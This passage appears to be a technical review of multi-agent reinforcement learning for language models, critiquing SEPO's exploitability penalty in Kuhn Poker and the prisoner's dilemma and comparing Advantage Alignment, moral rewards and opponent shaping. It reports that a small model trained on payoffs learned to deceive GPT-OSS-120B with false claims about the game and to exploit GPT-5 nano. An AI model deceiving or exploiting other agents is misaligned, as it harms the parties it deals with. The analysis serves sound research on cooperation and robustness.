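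The formula does not divide by the standard deviation, so larger differences in payoff produce larger updates. A shared penalty would still cancel, since it would appear in both G(k,t) and the average.

Grouping the K games by random seed matters when the random deal affects the payoffs. When Piche and colleagues removed this grouping, the average reward in their coin-splitting game fell from 41.34 to 26.96, about what greedy agents earn against each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average reward stayed at 2.96. That game has no random deal, so all its games effectively share a seed already.

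This baseline still compares situations that may differ. From round 2 onwards, the agent that defected earlier earns 18 points and the other earns 21, so the first agent's return to cooperation has an advantage of −3. Yet cooperating is a sensible choice from that position, because the agent would earn only 16 points if it defected once more before cooperating.

That comparison would require training to sample several moves from the same position. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do this with a multi-turn version of GRPO in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*. They calculate each move's advantage relative to other moves sampled from the same state, then add the discounted advantages of later turns and of the final outcome. In their experiment, a Qwen2.5-7B model that searched Wikipedia before answering trivia questions scored 0.501 out of 1 for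 exact answers. It scored 0.335 when training merged the search and answer rewards into one number for the whole trajectory. When training rewarded only the final answer, the model ended up with a score of zero and no successful searches.

Their method is practical for two turns but not for eight, because K turns with G samples at each turn require G^(K−1) trajectories. With four samples per round, SEPO's eight-round prisoner's dilemma would require 4⁷ = 16,384 playthroughs for a single group. The baseline used by Piche and colleagues needs only K complete games per seed, so it is more realistic for repeated games, although its comparisons are less exact.

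### What the ablation can show

Arumugam and colleagues support their explanation with an ablation, which changes one component of a method to see what it contributes. In the prisoner's dilemma, they trained one version with advantages calculated over whole episodes and another with advantages calculated for each round. The whole-episode version had an exploit-pool advantage of 0.33 ± 0.02 over 100 steps. The round-by-round version reached 0.312 ± 0.011 by step 35 and then stabilised.

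The gap is 0.018, or about 5% of the first figure. If the ranges are standard errors and the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 0.023, so the result is compatible with no difference.

There may also have been little room for improvement. Tit-for-tat loses 5 points to AlwaysDefect in the first round and nothing after that, which is 0.625 a round over eight rounds. It breaks even against a script that alternates between defection and cooperation, starting with defection. Its average loss against the two adversaries is therefore 0.3125 a round, almost exactly the figure for the round-by-round version. If the ablation used this scale, both models were already playing about as safely as tit-for-tat, and could improve further mainly by giving up cooperation in the first round. But the scale is uncertain, because Arumugam and colleagues say that 0.33 matches the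 base model, while the values they report elsewhere for the base models in this game are 0.625 or 0.703 for Gemma 4 and 5.000 for Qwen 3.5.

A larger gap would not have shown that the penalty worked either, because the two versions also assign credit for payoffs differently. Suppose one rollout against tit-for-tat defects only in round 1 and another only in round 2. Both earn 23 points, so comparing their totals gives no signal, but comparing them round by round shows differences in rounds 1, 2 and 3. Training can therefore differ between the two versions even if the penalty has disappeared from both.

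The appendix also claims that whole-episode advantages vanish because the warm-started model is almost deterministic. Comparing rollouts round by round helps when they differ in play but earn the same total reward. If the rollouts are identical, every round is tied too, and the model learns nothing from either comparison.

To isolate the penalty's effect, the ablation would have to keep the round-by-round calculation and compare the chosen penalty weights with weights of zero. An even easier check is to record each rollout's penalty and calculate the standard deviation within the group. If it were zero, the penalty would have cancelled out. A positive value would show that the penalties differed, but not whether the agent's moves or luck in separate games caused the differences.

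The code could show which calculation was run. The abstract links to an anonymised repository, while the reproducibility statement says the code will be released upon publication. Until someone has checked the code against the formulas, the method described in the paper gives no reason to attribute any change in the weights to the penalties.

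## The exploitability penalty and Kuhn Poker

Kuhn Poker is the best test of the exploitability penalty among SEPO's games. It is zero-sum, so a policy's worst case has a clear benchmark, and the game is small enough for that worst case to be calculated exactly. The only terms that count in this game are the agent's payoff, the exploitability penalty e (with a weight of 1.5) and the drift penalty.

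### Exploitability, exact and estimated

The value of a two-player zero-sum game is what a player earns on average when both sides play an equilibrium strategy. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define exploitability as the gap between this value and the policy's worst case:

exploitability of π = v* − min over π′ of v(π, π′),

where v* is the value of the game to the player using π, and v(π, π′) is that player's expected payoff against an opponent using π′. An equilibrium strategy earns at least v* against anyone, so its exploitability is zero.

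In poker a player may act first in one hand and second in the next, so a complete policy has an exploitability in each seat. The sum of the two is called NashConv, and Timbers and colleagues divide it by the number of players to get an average. One seat's value is the negative of the other's, so the values cancel in the sum, and NashConv equals the sum of the best responder's winnings in the two seats.

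This calculation is easy in Kuhn Poker. Each player can face only six situations, two for each of the three cards, and has two moves in each. Each player therefore has 2⁶ = 64 strategies without randomisation, and one of them is always a best response. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) tries all 64 for each player to measure how quickly several algorithms approach equilibrium. The fastest, CFR+, repeatedly shifts each decision towards the moves that would have done better. It brought the two players' combined exploitability below 0.01 chips within 340 iterations.

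A similar check would work for a language model. Sampling 100 replies in each of the 12 situations takes 1,200 decisions, not much more than SEPO's evaluation, where the model played 120 hands against each scripted opponent. A model may play differently depending on earlier hands in the episode, so the check would have to include some of those histories.

Arumugam and colleagues instead estimate e from two scripts, NashApprox and AlwaysBet. They define e both as the adversary's lead over the agent and as the adversary's payoff minus what the agent would earn against a passive opponent, which for Kuhn Poker they describe only as "ante-only". Neither matches the definition above. In a zero-sum game, the adversary's lead is twice its winnings, and it ignores the advantage one seat has over the other. They acknowledge that e does not measure worst-case exploitability, but they still claim "zero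 exploitability in Kuhn Poker (both models)" in their conclusion.

### Equilibrium play in Kuhn Poker

The first player has a family of equilibrium strategies, one for each bluffing probability α between 0 and 1/3, while the second player has only one.

| Card | First player, opening | First player, facing a bet | Second player, after a pass | Second player, facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bets with probability α | Folds | Bets with probability 1/3 | Folds |
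| Queen | Passes | Calls with probability α + 1/3 | Passes | Calls with probability 1/3 |
| King | Bets with probability 3α | Calls | Bets | Calls |

The probabilities keep the opponent from gaining by changing its play. For example, the first player bets the king three times as often as the jack. A second player who calls with the queen therefore wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 otherwise, for an average loss of 1 chip, the same as folding. If the first player bluffed less often, the second player would do better by always folding the queen, and if it bluffed more often, the second player would do better by calling.

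The first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand because the second player sees the first player's move before acting. This is easiest to check when α = 0. The first player then averages −1 with the jack, −1/3 with the queen and +7/6 with the king, for a mean of −1/18. The other values of α give the same result. Arumugam and colleagues describe the version with α = 1/3, in which the first player always bets the king.

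### What happened to the two models

| Model and stage | Payoff per hand | e | Published safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | −0.256 | 0.211 | −1.398 |
| Gemma 4, warm-start | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.931 |
| Gemma 4, SEPO step 75 | 0.222 | 0.000 | −0.384 |
| Gemma 4, SEPO final | 0.249 | 0.000 | −0.379 |
| Qwen 3.5, original | 0.033 | 0.705 | −3.686 |
| Qwen 3.5, warm-start | −0.113 | 0.347 | −3.142 |
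| Qwen 3.5, SEPO step 75 | −0.267 | 0.000 | −1.709 |
| Qwen 3.5, SEPO final | 0.031 | 0.847 | −4.599 |

None of the eight safety scores equals the payoff minus 1.5 times e. Arumugam and colleagues rescale payoffs before training, but that would not explain the difference, because multiplying Gemma's positive totals by a positive number can't produce negative scores. The payoffs and e values are more useful here than the scores.

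Gemma reached an e of zero by imitating examples, before any reinforcement learning, so the exploitability penalty can't have caused that improvement and had nothing left to reduce. During reinforcement learning, Gemma's payoff rose to 0.249 chips per hand. Arumugam and colleagues conclude that the warm-start had taught Gemma the equilibrium strategy and that SEPO then raised its payoff within the equilibrium.

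Qwen is the only model whose e fell to zero during reinforcement learning, but by the final checkpoint e had risen to 0.847, higher than in the original model. Arumugam and colleagues attribute this rise to drift away from the reference model and report step 75 as the best checkpoint. Between step 75 and the final checkpoint, training raised the payoff from −0.267 to 0.031 but made the full objective much worse. A penalty that cancels out of the updates would allow this.

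Qwen's payoff at step 75 also contradicts the claim that it had reached equilibrium. An equilibrium player loses at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand on average, in either seat and against any opponent. Qwen lost an average of 0.267 chips per hand to the training pool. If the evaluation covered 120 hands against each of the three training opponents, chance would typically shift this average by only about 0.07, a third of the gap between Qwen's loss and the equilibrium limit.

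NashApprox was in both pools, which makes this result even stranger. An e of zero implies NashApprox gained nothing against Qwen. If that was also true in the training games, the other two scripts, TightP and LooseA, must have won about 0.4 chips per hand from Qwen on average. If they had been in the exploit pool, e would have been far from zero.

### A weakness that the exploit pool misses

A policy can do well against both adversaries in the exploit pool and still lose to a simple opponent. One such opponent, playing second, calls every bet with the queen or king, folds the jack, and after a pass bets only the king, so it never bluffs. The following averages, in chips per hand, follow from the rules and are not in Arumugam and colleagues' paper.

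| Opponent | With the jack | With the queen | With the king | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlwaysBet | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1/3 |
| Equilibrium player (α = 1/3) | −1 | −1/3 | +3/2 | +1/18 |
| Best responder | −1 | −1/2 | +1 | −1/6 |

The best responder bets only with the king, and a second player holding the queen calls and loses 2 chips. With any other card, the best responder passes, then folds if the second player bets. The second player makes that bet only with a king, so folding limits the best responder's loss to 1 chip. The second player's exploitability is 1/18 + 1/6 = 2/9, but its e is zero because neither adversary in the exploit pool gains anything over it.

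Having the agent play both seats would not solve this. A first player that uses the same strategy, betting only the king and always calling with the queen, also loses 1/6 per hand to a best responder. It averages 1/3 per hand against AlwaysBet, assuming the script also calls bets, and −1/18, the equilibrium value, against an equilibrium opponent.

Calling every bet with the queen is the best response to AlwaysBet, so a working penalty based on this script could teach the habit that the best responder punishes. Folding every queen would not show up in e either, because an agent that calls only with the king breaks even against AlwaysBet. It wins 2 chips with the king and loses 1 with each of the other cards.

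An equilibrium opponent is no better at revealing such habits. Its probabilities make the agent's alternatives equally good, so the agent earns the same however often it calls with the queen or bluffs with the jack. NashApprox can still gain from a blunder such as folding the king, but not from bluffing or calling at the wrong frequency, and getting those frequencies right is the difficult part of Kuhn Poker.

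### Adversaries that learn

The scripts don't expose the weakness because they never change. Exploitability descent, the method of Lockhart and colleagues, would start by computing a best response to the example policy, which would be the opponent that bets only with the king. Against that opponent, calling with the queen loses 2 chips and folding loses 1, so the update would lower the policy's probability of calling. It would also raise the probability of bluffing with the jack, because this opponent folds the queen when it faces a bet.

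The corrections stop in the right place because the best response changes as the agent's strategy does. The opponent gains by bluffing once the agent calls with the queen less than a third of the time, and by calling with the queen once the agent bluffs with the jack more than a third of the time. Kuhn Poker was one of the four games in which Lockhart and colleagues tested the method. In Leduc Poker, a larger game with six cards and two rounds of betting, a neural network trained this way reached an exploitability of 0.08 after 100,000 iterations, but each update needs an exact best response.

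A second approach keeps the old adversaries and adds new ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) call it policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Each player starts with one policy that moves at random. In every cycle, reinforcement learning trains an approximate best response to a mixture of the other player's policies. The new policies join the population, and simulated games fill in a table of how each policy does against the others. A solver then uses the table to choose the next mixture.

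The mixture prevents the agent from swapping one weakness for another. Suppose the second player in the example learns to beat the opponent that bets only the king, and now folds every queen. If it still never bluffs, a new opponent that also bets the jack wins 1/6 per hand, as much as before. The agent must face both opponents to learn that it should sometimes call.

Lanctot and colleagues measured how badly policies can overfit to the opponents they trained with. In a laser-tag game, they paired policies from separate training runs that differed only in the random seed. The policies lost 34% to 72% of the reward they earned with their original partners, depending on the map. Policies trained with a faster variant of PSRO lost 5.5% to 15%. PSRO's main drawback is the computation it requires. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies the simulated games needed for the payoff table as the primary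 bottleneck. With a language model, each game would also require generating text.

To evaluate an agent, it is enough to freeze it and train one new opponent against it. Timbers and colleagues train the opponent with reinforcement learning and a search that looks ahead through possible moves. The opponent's winnings are a lower bound on what an exact best response could win. In one version of two-player Texas hold'em, a policy that moves at random loses 8.80 big blinds a game to an exact best response, and the trained opponent won 8.71. Local best response, an older method that uses a poker-specific rule to estimate the value of each move, won only 5.69. But against a policy that always calls, the trained opponent won 1.61 out of a possible 2.33, while local best response won 2.31.

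Their Go experiment resembles the Kuhn Poker example. They trained a version of AlphaZero that won every game against two established Go programs. The opponent trained specifically against this agent still learned to beat it, by steering games towards final positions that the agent misjudged. The exploit depended on a scoring rule in the software, and human players would have counted those games as wins for the agent. Even so, the results against the two fixed programs had not revealed the problem.

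A trained opponent can also fail to find a weakness that exists. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' method beat an early version of their agent but not later versions, even though these were weak by the standards of chess programs. They think the opponent never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. An exploitability estimate of zero is therefore more convincing if the same training method has succeeded against other policies. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) includes such a comparison for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. New opponents won about 1.0 unit a round against an agent early in training, and about 0.25 against later versions.

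Training an opponent is worthwhile only when an exact calculation is impractical. For a policy stored as a table in Leduc Poker, Timbers and colleagues calculated the exact best response in 30 microseconds, while their method took 150 seconds. No-limit Texas hold'em is far too large for an exact calculation, so *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) used roughly 12 CPU hours of local best response for each checkpoint. Kuhn Poker is even smaller than Leduc Poker, so the exact calculation was the obvious choice for SEPO.

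### Winning from other players' mistakes

Gemma's final payoff of 0.249 must come mostly from its opponents' mistakes. No strategy can earn more than 1/18 of a chip per hand against equilibrium play, and only the second player can earn that much. If NashApprox plays the equilibrium and the three training opponents count equally, TightP and LooseA must have lost about 0.35 chips per hand to Gemma on average.

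This doesn't prove that Gemma left the equilibrium. An equilibrium player can profit from mistakes without trying to. Suppose the second player calls every bet and never bets itself. A first player using the equilibrium strategy with α = 1/3 earns 2/9 per hand, because the opponent calls its kings too often. With α = 0, it never bets and earns nothing extra.

To win more, the first player has to take a risk:

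| First player's strategy | Payoff against the caller | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium, α = 0 | 0 | −1/18 |
| Equilibrium, α = 1/3 | 2/9 | −1/18 |
| As with α = 1/3, but never bets the jack | 1/3 | −1/9 |

Bluffing an opponent who never folds is pointless, so dropping the bluff raises the payoff by 1/9. But every bet then signals a king, so an opponent who notices can fold every queen, which lowers the worst-case payoff by 1/18.

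SEPO's objective would still favor taking this risk if e measured exploitability exactly. With the caller as the only training opponent, dropping the bluff raises the payoff by 1/9 and the penalty by 1.5 × 1/18 = 1/12, so the objective rises by 1/36. With a weight above 2, the objective would favor keeping the bluff. No weight would stop the agent from taking advantage of the caller as long as its own worst case didn't get worse, but taking advantage of an opponent's mistakes is a legitimate part of poker.

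Experiments with larger games show how much a player can forgo by playing safe. Timbers and colleagues matched a near-equilibrium player against one trained for 100,000 episodes with ordinary reinforcement learning. In Leduc Poker, the second player was slightly more exploitable after this training than a player that acts at random. The near-equilibrium player beat it, but won only about 30% of what a best responder could have won. In Liar's Dice, the figure was 87%. The extreme case is rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium player chooses at random and so only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

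Lanctot and colleagues found the same trade-off between training methods. In two-player Leduc Poker, neural fictitious self-play, which trains against an average of past play, eventually had lower exploitability than PSRO. But the PSRO policies won more from a fixed set of opponents, probably because they had learned to recognise opponents' flaws and adjust during a game. Exploitability was lowest when PSRO's solver had to spread its mixture more evenly over the population, while winnings against a fixed opponent were highest when it could concentrate on fewer policies.

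A player can sometimes exploit an opponent and still keep its overall guarantee by risking only what the opponent has already lost through mistakes. In Kuhn Poker, calling a bet with the jack is always a mistake, because the jack can't win and the call loses one extra chip. Suppose the first player starts with the equilibrium strategy at α = 1/3 and stops bluffing only after seeing such a call. Each hand without the bluff loses at most 1/18 of a chip on average relative to the guarantee, so the extra chip covers 18 of these hands. Even if the opponent's call was a trap, the first player's expected total would be no worse than if it had played the equilibrium throughout.

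*AlphaExploitem* (2026) trains an agent, which is not a language model, to learn from earlier hands in this way. It tests the agent in Kuhn and Leduc Poker with the session history visible and hidden, which separates adaptation to the opponent from ordinary good play. According to the paper, the agent exploits weak strategies, including some absent from training, and plays appropriately against strong ones. This is promising, but testing against a fixed set of opponents can't establish the agent's worst case, for the same reason as in SEPO.

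### Language models that learn by self-play

Several recent projects train language models on Kuhn Poker, often by self-play, where the model plays against a copy of itself. The opponent improves along with the agent, so training doesn't depend on a fixed list of scripted opponents. But a policy's average payoff against an identical copy, with both seats counted equally, is always zero, however exploitable the policy is, so exploitability still has to be measured separately.

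Some of these projects use poker mainly to train reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on zero-sum games for this purpose, and *Stratagem* (2026) combines Kuhn Poker with tic-tac-toe and a trading game. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by self-play and tested it on questions unrelated to games. After training on Kuhn Poker, the model's score rose from 90.2 to 91.6 on the MATH benchmark and from 37.9 to 41.4 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It stayed at 40.0 on AIME, a mathematics competition. The model could have made these gains without learning to bluff at the right rate.

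Other projects train models to adapt to their opponents. *MAGE* (2026) gives the model a prompt that includes past games and its reflections on them, and instructs it to maximise its chips over the long run. *EpiAgent* (2026) has the model infer which of four playing styles its opponent follows and predict the next move. The winner in *EpiAgent* is whoever has the most chips after five rounds, which changes the best strategy. A player who is behind in the last round should take a bet that loses chips on average if it offers the only chance of catching up. The single-hand equilibrium and its value of −1/18 are therefore no longer the right benchmarks. Both still apply to SEPO's models, because SEPO counts average chips per hand.

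## Exploiting and being exploited in the prisoner's dilemma

Profiting from an opponent's mistakes is a normal part of poker, but in the prisoner's dilemma, betraying a cooperator lowers the players' combined score, because the betrayer gains 2 points and the other player loses 3. A good player of the repeated game should therefore avoid betraying partners who cooperate and stop cooperating with partners who betray it, as tit-for-tat does.

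### What payoff-only training teaches

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against copies of themselves. The models played the prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing items, for ten rounds each.

In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each player values an item at 1 or 10, and both see all the values. Each then demands a quantity of every type. If the demands for a type exceed the supply, the game divides it in proportion to the demands.

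Suppose one player values hats at 10, the other values books at 10, and they value everything else at 1. A player who shares demands all of the type it prefers, none of the other player's favourite, and half the balls. The rules then give these payoffs to the player choosing the row:

| | Other player shares | Other player demands everything |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 105 | 53.3 |
| Demands everything | 111.7 | 60 |

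This is a prisoner's dilemma. Demanding everything always pays more, but both players do much better if they share.

Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10, while the other values them at 1. The players exchange one message each and then make their demands. If they tell the truth and always give the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points a round. If both always demand all ten, each averages 27.5. Both players see the hands and demands after every round, so they can punish a lie later.

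All the models ended up playing greedily. In the prisoner's dilemma, their payoffs started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In the item games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling into greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low payoffs and went straight to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the trained agents demanded every item, even those their partner valued more. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands and then demanded all the coins.

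Repetition makes cooperation possible in these games, but payoff-only training treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. As long as the partner doesn't retaliate reliably, the agent scores higher in games where it defects more, so GRPO reinforces defection. The partner is a copy of the agent, so it learns to defect too. Once both defect, an agent that cooperates alone earns 0 instead of 1, so training gives it no incentive to return to cooperation.

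The small model that convinced GPT-OSS-120B that scissors beat rock also learned to do so from payoffs alone. It began to outscore GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps. In the published example, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and didn't include the possibility that its partner was lying. Piche and colleagues found similar exploitation of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, starting after about 150 steps, although they could afford only one training run against it. Both exploited models ran at low reasoning effort, so the experiments don't show whether more reasoning would have protected them.

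### Advantage Alignment

To teach reciprocity, Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that others had developed for small neural networks. It keeps each player's payoffs unchanged and alters the credit that a move receives in training. The credit for the agent's move in round t is

credit(t) = A(t) + β · γ · S(t) · B(t), with S(t) = sum over earlier rounds k of γ^(t−k) · A(k).

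A is the agent's own advantage and B is its partner's. S is the sum of the agent's advantages from earlier rounds, discounted by γ < 1 so that recent rounds count more. The coefficient β sets the strength of the new term, and setting it to zero gives payoff-only training.

The effect of the new term depends on the signs of S and B:

| | Move helps the partner (B above 0) | Move hurts the partner (B below 0) |
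|---|---|---|
| Agent has done well so far (S above 0) | Reinforces the move | Discourages the move |
| Agent has done badly so far (S below 0) | Discourages the move | Reinforces the move |

An agent therefore learns to treat its partner well if the partner has treated it well, and to retaliate if the partner has betrayed it. But S measures only how well the agent did, so it is also positive when the agent did well by betraying a cooperator. The term then trains the agent to treat its victim better.

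The new term doesn't always outweigh self-interest. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator instead of defecting costs the agent 2 points and gives its partner 3. Training divided payoffs by 5 and used a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.9. For the same S, cooperation therefore receives

−0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 × S = 0.27·S − 0.4

more credit than defection. This is positive only if S is above about 1.5. With a lower S, training still favours the betrayal.

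Agents become greedy if β is too small, but if it is too large they can raise the new term by doing badly on purpose, because two negative advantages multiply to a positive number. Piche and colleagues used the smallest value that reliably prevented greedy play, which was 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, 1 in Split No-Comm and 2 in Trust-and-Split. The partner's payoffs are also required to calculate B during training, though not to run the finished agent. They are easy to get in a simulation but much harder to get when the partner belongs to another company.

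In half of the training games, on average, the agent faced an older version of itself instead of the current one. Without these older opponents, the average reward in Split No-Comm fell from 111.4 to 82.7, but the results in the other two games changed little. Older opponents were not enough on their own, since when β was zero, agents earned 1.0 a round in the prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for mutual defection, and close to the greedy payoff in the other games.

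Piche and colleagues then tested Qwen-2.5-7B agents from eight training runs against cooperative and greedy players. These opponents were scripts in Split No-Comm and other trained models in Trust-and-Split, where the cooperative ones had learned to maximise the two players' total payoff.

| Players | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
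| Advantage Alignment agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment agent and greedy player | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The agents defended themselves well against greedy players, who gained little from them but earned more than twice as much as the cooperators they met. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with each other and with a constant cooperator. Against a constant defector, they lost mainly in the first round.

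Advantage Alignment agents were less successful at not exploiting others. In Split No-Comm, two perfect cooperators would average 127.5 points each, but a cooperator paired with an Advantage Alignment agent averaged about 25 points less. Failed training runs explain part of this loss, because two of the eight runs in each item game ended in greedy play. If those two agents treated cooperators as the greedy players in the table did, the other six earned about 131 points in Split No-Comm and left cooperators with about 114. On the same assumption, both sides earned about 43 points in Trust-and-Split. The successful agents would therefore have exploited cooperators moderately in Split No-Comm and not at all in Trust-and-Split.

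A harder test is to freeze an agent and train a new opponent against it, as Timbers and colleagues did in poker and Go. Piche and colleagues used payoff-only training for the new opponent, the same method they had used to train agents that learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. Against Advantage Alignment agents, the new opponent learned to cooperate because they retaliated when it defected. This is better evidence that the agents resist exploitation than a result against two fixed scripts, although an opponent trained another way might still find a weakness.

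The method has worked only with Qwen 2.5 so far. With the same settings, all three runs of another open model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text. Untrained models that were only told to play tit-for-tat did so reasonably well in the prisoner's dilemma but did not cooperate robustly in the item games.

### What changed under SEPO

In the prisoner's dilemma, SEPO gives e a weight of 2.4. Arumugam and colleagues report these results:

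| Model and stage | Payoff per round | e | External cost | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, original | 2.741 | 0.703 | 0.155 | +0.761 |
| Gemma 4, warm-start | 2.719 | 0.828 | 0.153 | +0.455 |
| Gemma 4, SEPO step 25 | 2.745 | 0.703 | 0.159 | +0.772 |
| Qwen 3.5, original | 1.641 | 5.000 | 0.146 | −13.109 |
| Qwen 3.5, warm-start | 1.773 | 3.125 | 0.278 | −7.894 |
| Qwen 3.5, SEPO final | 2.379 | 1.250 | 0.261 | −1.847 |

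Qwen's e fell by three quarters and its payoff rose by almost half, although its external cost also rose. Exactly half of the fall in e came from the warm-start, before reinforcement learning began. Gemma's e rose during the warm-start and then returned to roughly its original value.

The paper's text gives different figures for Gemma than its table does. In the text, e is 0.625 at every stage, every safety score is negative, and the warm-start improved the score from −0.297 to −0.048. In the table, every safety score is positive and the warm-start made Gemma less safe.

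The printed formula for e doesn't show which is right. It takes the adversary's payoff and subtracts a fair payoff, which in this game is the 3 points a player earns from mutual cooperation. An adversary can earn at most 5 points a round, so e could never exceed 2, but Qwen's original value is 5. Tit-for-tat's score would be below zero, because an adversary that always defects averages only 1.5 points a round against tit-for-tat.

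The numbers fit much better with the paper's other definition, the adversary's lead over the agent averaged over the eight rounds. This is inferred, since the paper does not show the calculation. Each round in which the agent cooperates and the adversary defects increases that lead by 5 points, which adds 5/8 = 0.625 to that game's e. Gemma's values in the table also fit. If the adversaries exploited Gemma in 45 rounds across the 40 evaluation games, net of any rounds in which Gemma exploited them, e would be 45 × 0.625 / 40 = 0.703. With 53 such rounds, it would be 0.828.

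A value of 0.625 therefore means one exploited round per game, which is what tit-for-tat loses to a constant defector. If the alternating script starts by cooperating, tit-for-tat loses a net one round to it too, so its average loss over the two adversaries is 0.625.

This undermines the claim by Arumugam and colleagues that Gemma does not approach tit-for-tat. Gemma's e was at or slightly above tit-for-tat's, and it earned about 2.7 points a round, close to the 3 points for full cooperation. Gemma probably reciprocated from the start and had little left to learn. We can't tell from the figures which reciprocal strategy it used, because tit-for-tat and GrimTrigger, the script that never forgives a defection, both lose exactly one round to a constant defector.

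On the same scale, Qwen's values of 5.000, 3.125 and 1.250 correspond to 8, 5 and 2 exploited rounds per game. Arumugam and colleagues say Qwen's change is consistent with convergence towards reciprocal cooperation, but after training Qwen was still exploited in twice as many rounds as tit-for-tat. Gemma was closer to tit-for-tat than Qwen was.

Qwen's original value is still too high to be an average over both adversaries. Qwen's values may come only from games against the constant defector. If they are instead totals over eight rounds, the column reports the two models on different scales.

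Qwen's original payoff of 1.641 points a round is also too low for a model that always cooperates. Such a model would earn 3 points a round against tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and GrimTrigger, and so average at least 2.25 across the four training opponents. Qwen must therefore have defected against some opponents that were willing to cooperate, even though it apparently never defected against the one that always defected.

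Payoff, e and external cost leave about 2.5 points of the original Qwen's negative safety score unexplained, but almost none of Gemma's. If the score follows SEPO's formula, this remainder is the collusion term, c. Gemma probably cooperated with the always-cooperating partner and received no penalty, so c seems to punish taking from that partner, not mutual cooperation. Qwen's remainder fell to about 0.8 after SEPO.

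Even so, the penalties may not have caused Qwen's improvement. Once GrimTrigger starts defecting, an agent earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so training against GrimTrigger on payoff alone could teach Qwen to stop cooperating with a constant defector.

### Penalising the betrayal itself

A simpler way to discourage exploitation is to penalise the move that causes it. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) bases its rewards on moral philosophy. One reward subtracts 3 points each time the agent breaks a rule against defecting when its partner cooperated in the previous round. Another, based on utilitarianism, gives the agent the total payoff of both players.

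Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, trained for 1,000 episodes against tit-for-tat, with five runs for each reward. In this version of the game, betraying a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5. The prompt showed the payoffs and each player's last move, and labelled the moves action1 and action2.

| Reward | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|
| Own payoff | Defects |
| Penalty of 3 for defecting after the partner cooperated | Almost never betrays a cooperator, and mostly cooperates |
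| Total payoff of both players | Cooperates |
| Own payoff minus the same penalty | Avoids betraying cooperators, and otherwise cooperates and defects about equally often |

The last reward produces reciprocity because it penalizes defection only after the partner has cooperated. With these payoffs, defecting always earns exactly 1 point more than cooperating in the current round. The penalty, when it applies, turns that gain into a loss of 2 points. An agent that looks only at the current round should therefore copy its partner's last move, which is tit-for-tat.

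This may also explain the even split between cooperation and defection. Two players who copy each other stay in the pattern they start with, and each training episode started from a random pair of previous moves. Players kept cooperating if both had cooperated before, and kept defecting if both had defected.

This penalty applies only to the move that broke the rule, so unlike SEPO's shared penalty, it does not cancel out when training compares moves. It also requires knowing only the partner's last move, not its payoffs. But it needs a definition of cooperation, which is already part of the prisoner's dilemma but would be much harder to write for a negotiation.

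Rewarding total payoff has a different weakness, in that it can teach an agent to let itself be exploited. The model that Tennant and colleagues trained this way cooperated regardless of its opponent's last move. Piche and colleagues used the same kind of reward to train the cooperative Trust-and-Split players that earned 17.5 points against greedy players, who earned 50.6. Under SEPO's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a defector gives the two players 5 points in total, while defecting in return gives them 2, so an agent rewarded only for the total does better by cooperating.

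Tennant and colleagues also trained pairs of language models together. The results were similar, with somewhat more defection under the utilitarian and combined rewards. In another experiment, they trained a model on its own payoff for 500 episodes and then on one of the two moral rewards for 500 more. The second stage undid much of the selfish strategy, and in later tests the model behaved much like models trained only on the moral reward.

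The trained models then played four other games with different payoffs, to test whether what they had learned carried over. The moves had new names, and the opponent moved at random. Models trained on the rule almost never betrayed a cooperator in any of the games, and mostly defected after a defection. The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, even one where the players earn the most in total by both defecting, so it had learned to cooperate rather than to maximise total payoff.

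The transfer may be less impressive than it looks. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of action1 and action2 after training, the models' behaviour changed, which shows that they had attached meanings to those particular words. Cooperation was still the lower-numbered option under the new names, action3 and action4, so a model could have carried over a habit of choosing that option after seeing it. The models also tended to repeat their training behaviour in unrelated prompts that mentioned a game or another agent's previous action, even when the prompts gave no payoffs.

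### Steering an opponent that is still learning

So far, the agent's opponent has been a script, a frozen model or a copy of the agent. If the opponent learns during play, the agent can also choose moves to influence what the opponent learns. This is called opponent shaping, and Advantage Alignment is one version of it. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduces another, ShapeLLM, and uses it both to exploit opponents and to help them.

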